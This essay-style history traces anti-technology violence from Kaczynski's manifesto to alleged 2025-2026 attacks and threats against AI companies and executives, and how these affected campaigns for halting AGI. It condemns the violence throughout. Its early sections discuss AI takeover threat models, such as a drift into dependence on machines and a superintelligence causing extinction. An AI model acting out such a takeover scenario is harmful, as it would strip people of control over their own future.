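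## Anti-technology violence and the reputation of restriction, 1995 to 2026

The best-known modern opponent of technology was Theodore Kaczynski, a former mathematics professor whom the press called the Unabomber. Between 1978 and 1995 he killed three people and wounded many others with bombs. In September 1995 The Washington Post printed his manifesto, *Industrial Society and Its Future*, because he had offered to stop killing if it was published. Over the following years, several writers on AGI quoted its passage about intelligent machines, which exposed people who wanted to restrict the technology to guilt by association.

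### Kaczynski on dependence

Kaczynski asked readers to suppose that computer scientists had built machines that could do everything better than people. He did not expect people to hand power to the machines deliberately, or the machines to seize it. He expected a drift:

1. Society's problems become more complicated, and machines become more intelligent.
2. People let machines make more of the decisions, because the results are better.
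3. The decisions that keep society running become too complicated for any human to make.
4. People can no longer turn the machines off, because doing so "would amount to suicide".

He also thought that if people kept control, a tiny elite would run the large systems and no longer need anyone else's work. A ruthless elite might exterminate everybody else. A kind one would provide comforts and hobbies, with "treatment" for the dissatisfied, and he compared people living like this to domestic animals.

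The drift into dependence could happen with machines that always did as they were told and were much weaker than a superintelligence. The claim that a superintelligence would kill everyone is different, because it requires a machine whose goals conflict with people's needs and which is strong enough to win. That could happen within days of the machine's creation, before anybody depended on it.

The two dangers also call for different precautions. A society can guard against dependence by limiting how it uses AI, for instance by keeping enough people trained to run hospitals and power grids without it. To guard against extinction, it has to limit what anyone builds. A law that left advanced AI to a few licensed companies might make extinction less likely, but it could make rule by the elite Kaczynski described more likely.

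Samuel Butler had made much the same argument about dependence in 1863, before Kaczynski, and Sotala and Yampolskiy later described a similar process as the slow route to catastrophe. Kaczynski's remedy was far more extreme than theirs. He wanted a revolution to destroy the whole industrial system, including the farming and medicine that keep billions of people alive. The fourth step of his own argument is a strong objection to that plan, since people already depended on the system he wanted to turn off.

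### How Kurzweil, Joy, and Yampolskiy and Fox quoted him

Ray Kurzweil reprinted the passage in his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. Joy found the passage the most troubling part of the book, and said that readers learned who had written it only when they turned the page. He began handing the book to friends and watching their faces as they found out. His essay in Wired also quotes the passage before naming its author, so readers judge the argument before they know who made it.

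One of Kaczynski's bombs had gravely injured Joy's friend David Gelernter, a computer scientist, and Joy felt that he could easily have been the next target. He called the bombings murderous and criminally insane, but he admitted that he "saw some merit in the reasoning". He added that he was no Luddite and that the Industrial Revolution had improved life immeasurably.

Joy also took his worries to Danny Hillis, who had designed a powerful supercomputer. Hillis replied that the changes in Kurzweil's scenario, in which people merge with robots, would come gradually and people would get used to them. This may be reassuring about merging, but it does not answer Kaczynski, who was warning about exactly this kind of gradual change that people get used to.

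Yampolskiy and Fox quoted the part of Kaczynski's argument about drift but left out the part about an elite. They mentioned his terror campaign and then disputed his reasoning. They wrote that the risk from superintelligent machines "is extinction, not domination". They argued that humans and other animals want to dominate because evolution rewarded it, and that a machine need not share this desire. In their view, controlling people might still be useful to a machine near the human level, but a machine far above that level would not need people and would probably use up the resources they live on.

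Yampolskiy and Fox were partly arguing against a claim Kaczynski had not made, since he had said that the machines need not seize power. Their better objection was that people already depend on farming, transport and public health without fearing them, because these systems serve human purposes. But people can still understand and repair a transport system, whereas Kaczynski was describing machines whose decisions nobody could make or correct. Yampolskiy and Fox accepted this part of the danger and warned against entrusting the future to machines that do not do exactly what people want, because people "will not be able to take power back".

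### Neo-Luddism and the Mexican bombings of 2011

Neo-Luddism is opposition to modern technology as a whole. It is named after the English textile workers who broke machines in the early 19th century, though the name is a little unfair to them. Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, told the reporter Goldman (*Pause AI and Stop AI*, 2026) that the Luddites objected to how machines were disrupting their lives, not to technology as such. He said they turned to violence after nobody listened.

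Most neo-Luddites have been peaceful. In 1995 the writer Kirkpatrick Sale smashed a computer on a New York stage in protest, but he did not attack anyone. The violent minority has never shared a single doctrine. HSToday's *Eco-Radicalism, Insurrectionary Anarchism, and Eco-Fascism* traces the American history of anti-technology extremism through several ideologies.

The early opponents of AGI were not neo-Luddites in this sense. Joy had co-founded a computer company, and McKibben accepted medical treatments for inherited disease. Berglas came closest, because his limit on processors would have affected nearly everyone, but he thought people would keep almost all the useful applications of computers. Critics did not always make this distinction. Hughes, for example, called the movement that Joy encouraged neo-Luddite.

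In August 2011 a parcel bomb injured two professors at a campus of the Monterrey Institute of Technology near Mexico City. A group calling itself Individuals Tending Toward the Wild claimed responsibility. In its statement, the group praised Kaczynski, condemned nanotechnology and predicted machines that would copy themselves without human help, which Joy had also feared most. The group claimed several other attacks on scientists in Mexico. The physicist Gerardo Herrera Corral, whose brother was one of the injured professors, appealed in *Nature* to colleagues around the world to take precautions and stand up to the bombers.

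The attacks embarrassed peaceful critics of nanotechnology. Silvia Ribeiro directed Latin American work at the ETC Group, which had asked for a moratorium on the research. She complained that the bombs helped nanotechnology by polarising the debate. This was a campaigner's impression, though she was well placed to notice such an effect.

### Whether the risk community feared the comparison

There is little direct evidence that fear of this association shaped the risk community before 2015. The clearest example is from December 2012, when Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed deleting LessWrong posts that advocated violence against identifiable people. His main reasons were that such talk made violence more likely and that it made the forum look bad. But the rule concerned violence and did not discourage anyone from proposing a treaty or a ban.

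Yampolskiy and Fox's paper is evidence on the other side. The Singularity Institute put its name at the top of a version that quoted the Unabomber at length and, on the same page, recommended that boards be able to ban AGI projects. If the institute had dreaded being compared to him, it would probably have asked Yampolskiy and Fox to cut the quotation, which they disagreed with anyway.

The later testimony, such as Katja Grace's and Steven Byrnes's 2022 remarks about Luddites, is mostly about ridicule. Worry about looking foolish may keep people away from a cause as firmly as worry about looking dangerous. But neither worry explains much about the years before 2015, when members of the community repeatedly said they rejected a halt because it could not work.

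### Threats and attacks in 2025 and 2026

The association became a practical problem after campaigns for a halt had formed. Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter belonged to PauseAI until Holly Elmore, who leads its American organisation, expelled them. According to Goldman, they wanted to use illegal civil disobedience. In 2024 they founded Stop AI, which protested at OpenAI's offices.

In November 2025 Kirchner allegedly assaulted another of Stop AI's leaders during a dispute in which he reportedly suggested giving up nonviolence. Members then found his home unlocked and empty, and warned the big AI companies. On 21 November OpenAI told staff in San Francisco to shelter in place because callers had told the police that Kirchner was threatening to murder people at its offices. No attack followed, and he was still missing in April 2026.

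A more serious attack came on 10 April 2026. Prosecutors accuse Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's home in San Francisco, then trying to break into OpenAI's headquarters and threatening to burn the building and kill the people inside. Nobody was hurt. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026), police found him with a document calling for the killing of AI executives and investors.

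Local prosecutors charged a Texas man with attempted murder and attempted arson, according to Bloomberg's *Texas Man Charged With Attempted Murder of Sam Altman* (2026). He pleaded not guilty, and no court has convicted him. In June, police were looking for a woman who might have helped him, according to Maxwell's *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* (2026). New details about his mental health emerged at a July hearing, as ABC7 San Francisco reported in *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026).

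Moreno-Gama does seem to have feared human extinction. eWeek's *Sam Altman Attack Suspect Warned AI Could 'Lead to Human Extinction'* quotes posts in which he called the development of AI "a race to the grave". He posted as "Butlerian Jihadist", after the Butlerian Jihad, the crusade against thinking machines in Frank Herbert's *Dune* novels. Many readers trace the crusade's name to Samuel Butler.

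Two days later the press reported a second attack on Altman's home. Police arrested two people for negligently firing a gun, but OpenAI said the incident had nothing to do with Altman.

Other threats followed. In *The AI Backlash Has Tech Executives Fearing for Their Lives*, a Wall Street Journal article, Ellis, Elinson and Li (2026) described a man who slipped into Anthropic's lobby on 15 April and told a guard that one of the company's executives was going to be killed. Another man allegedly threatened the children of Anthropic employees. He accused the company of theft, so his grievance does not seem to have been about human extinction.

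Many of the incidents have concerned data centres. Four days before the attack on Altman's home, someone fired 13 rounds into the house of Ron Gibson, an Indianapolis councillor who had supported a data centre in his district, and left a note that read "No Data Centers". The Soufan Center (2026), which studies terrorism, found that most of the violent rhetoric it surveyed threatened data centres, and that activists often directed abuse at local officials. In September, *Community debates over data centers boiling over into arrests, reported threats* (Gliha and Freeman, 2026) described threats to officials and arrests at public meetings across the United States. *Protestors Ransack AI Lab* (Wilkins, 2026) reported that protesters ransacked an AI laboratory the same month and left graffiti calling on people to burn data centres.

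People oppose data centres for many reasons, including noise, water use and electricity bills, and would often be content if the company built somewhere else. Most of these disputes have little to do with a campaign to halt AGI, but the public may not distinguish the two.

### How the campaigns responded

PauseAI and Stop AI both condemned the attack on Altman's home and said that Moreno-Gama had never been a member. PauseAI wrote in its *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) that he had joined its public chat server about two years earlier and posted 34 messages. None explicitly called for violence, but moderators had found one ambiguous and warned him. He had also joined Stop AI's forum and asked, "Will speaking about violence get me banned?" Someone answered with a firm yes, and he stopped posting there.

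Researchers and donors reacted the same way. Anthony Aguirre, CEO of the Future of Life Institute, called the attack "despicable and utterly indefensible" in *FLI CEO's statement on the attack against Sam Altman's home* (2026). Yudkowsky responded at length in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who takes the danger of extinction very seriously, gave the fullest response in *Political Violence Is Never Acceptable*. He thought nearly all the prominent people who shared his fear had handled the subject well. He asked the rest to stop calling AI developers "evil" or "murderers", even if they believed it, and to stop saying that the companies had brought violence on themselves. He thought it was still right to say that everyone will die if anyone builds a superintelligence, because that is a claim about cause and effect, not an accusation of a crime.

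Stop AI had been careless about this. Garry's List, a site hostile to the campaigns, quotes the group's claim to be slowing down OpenAI's "attempted murder of everyone". The phrase describes OpenAI's staff poorly, since most people there believe their work will benefit humanity. It also makes violence sound like self-defence, as the site complained, and that complaint is consistent with Mowshowitz's advice.

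Both groups also argued that peaceful campaigns prevent violence. Valerie Sizemore, one of Stop AI's leaders, told Goldman that nonviolent organising mattered more than ever, "to give people something other than violence to do". The claim is plausible, but neither group offered evidence for it. If the charges are true, Moreno-Gama knew about both campaigns and chose violence anyway, although any people whom the campaigns dissuaded from violence would have gone unnoticed.

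### How opponents of regulation used the attacks

Some opponents of regulation were trying to discredit the campaigns before any of this happened. Fortune (2025) reported that early in November 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist advising President Trump, blamed public distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex" funded by rich donors. The attack on Altman's home gave such critics a more serious charge. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, called the attack "the logical outcome" of the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global policy, said that the ideas of "the Doomers" had consequences. Wright's *Why Altman (and AI) is under attack* (2026) quotes both men. RealClearMarkets' *From Discord to Molotov Cocktails* (2026) went further and described AI doomers in general as having begun to commit violence.

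One claim is that warnings about extinction make violence more likely. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, an independent researcher who has followed the campaigns for years, believes that apocalyptic language can radicalise anxious young people even when it never mentions violence. Tech Policy Press compares the 2026 attack with Kaczynski's campaign and recommends less apocalyptic rhetoric. They may be right about a few people, but the evidence from Moreno-Gama is ambiguous, because someone already frightened and angry might seek out a server where people discuss extinction. Mowshowitz pointed out that nobody knows how much the language influenced Moreno-Gama and how much he was drawn to it.

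Even if the warnings do have this effect, people should not necessarily stop giving them. A doctor who warns of an epidemic may provoke somebody to attack a laboratory, but should still give the warning if it is true. Wright, who writes about politics and technology, thinks speakers are not morally responsible for crimes they neither advocate nor intend, though he accepts that they can learn to choose their words better. Gizmodo noted that AI executives also used to warn the public that AI might destroy the world, partly as a way of selling the technology. Altman signed a 2023 statement that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority.

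The other claim is that anyone who sincerely expects extinction ought to support violence. Some of Yudkowsky's critics used it to argue that he must be either dangerous or insincere. Nate Soares replied, "High stakes don't transform bad strategies into good ones." His answer is right even for someone who judges actions only by their results. If one chief executive is killed, the company appoints another and its competitors carry on. A worldwide halt needs governments to pass laws and sign treaties, and they are less likely to do so for a movement they regard as a terrorist threat. Most people also believe that murder is wrong whatever it might achieve, which is consistent with fearing extinction.

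Hugo de Garis had expected frightened people to conclude that they should attack first, but in 2026 almost everyone who publicly expressed a fear of extinction rejected that reasoning.

Other people blamed the AI industry. In *'AI evangelism' is contributing to anti-tech extremism, experts say* (Combs, 2026), researchers suggest that describing AI as both disruptive and inevitable can make people desperate. They also warn against treating a call for regulation as extremism. Wright similarly suspected that seeing wealthy investors block regulation inflames some people. He noted that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had given $50 million to a group that campaigns against politicians who support regulation.

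Like Weiss-Blatt's theory, this one has not been tested. But if hopelessness does contribute to violence, the most dangerous message may be that AI will kill everyone and that no law can stop it. Many in the risk community believed both claims before 2015. Campaigners for a treaty repeat the first but reject the second.

### Whether violence harms a peaceful cause

Anti-technology violence may affect public support for restriction, even though Kaczynski's crimes are irrelevant to whether people might become dependent on machines, and an attack on Altman's home is irrelevant to whether superintelligence is dangerous. KRDO, a Colorado television station, quotes the observation that movements like this one often "produce a radical flank", a faction with more extreme methods. Social scientists have found conflicting evidence on how such a faction affects the moderates.

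Several studies found that extreme or violent protest can hurt a movement. The psychologist Matthew Feinberg and colleagues reported in 2020 that people who read about extreme protests, such as ones that blocked traffic or damaged property, supported the movement less, partly because they identified less with the protesters. The same year, the political scientist Omar Wasow published a study of American protests in the 1960s. He estimated that violent protests in 1968 moved about 1.5% to 8% of white voters toward the Republicans, probably enough to decide that year's presidential election. He found that nonviolent protests moved white voters toward the Democrats.

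Other studies found that radical tactics can help moderate groups. In 2022 Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Feinberg published two experiments with almost 2,800 participants, one about animal rights and the other about climate change. People supported a moderate group more if another group in the same movement used radical tactics, including violence, because the moderates seemed more reasonable by comparison. A British survey found that after Just Stop Oil disrupted London's orbital motorway in November 2022, people who had become more aware of the group also tended to become more supportive of Friends of the Earth, a moderate organisation.

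These results are compatible. Feinberg's participants judged the movement whose members had behaved badly, and Wasow's voters reacted to a whole movement and the party they connected with it, whereas Simpson's participants could see that the moderate group was separate from the radical one. So the effect on PauseAI probably depends on whether people can tell it apart from Stop AI, and both of them from Moreno-Gama. The groups' similar names make this harder, and commentators who called him a "PauseAI activist" added to the confusion. PauseAI has a good reason to publicise how little he had to do with it, and it was fortunate to have already expelled Stop AI's founders.

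Still, few of these studies concern anything as serious as attempted murder, and most measure ordinary people's opinions. Officials may react differently. The U.S. Attorney's Office promised to treat the attack as domestic terrorism if the evidence showed that Moreno-Gama meant to change public policy by force. A legislator might then hesitate to meet a group whose name had appeared in the case. Some members of the public, meanwhile, cheered the attack on Instagram for reasons unrelated to extinction, which frightened Mowshowitz.

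An accusation of this kind can also harm the accuser. In May 2012 the Heartland Institute, an American think tank that disputes the dangers of climate change, put Kaczynski's face on a Chicago billboard with a caption saying he still believed in global warming. It took the billboard down within about a day, and several corporate donors left. Most people knew that a murderer's opinion of the climate was not evidence about it. Linking the AI campaigns to violence is more convincing, because the man accused of attacking Altman's home used their arguments.

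Early signs in 2026 do not suggest that the violence greatly harmed the cause. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) noted that most Americans were already pessimistic about AI, generally because of jobs and human relationships, and the attack gave them no reason to worry less about either. In a statement quoted in Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts*, Altman asked people to "de-escalate the rhetoric and tactics" but also called the fear of AI justified. Five months later he joined the other company heads who wanted AI to develop more slowly. Support might have grown faster without the attack, and a killing would probably have changed the debate much more. In October, *Will AI Concerns Become a New Source of Terrorism?* (McCabe, 2026) already compared anti-AI violence with the origins of earlier terrorist causes.
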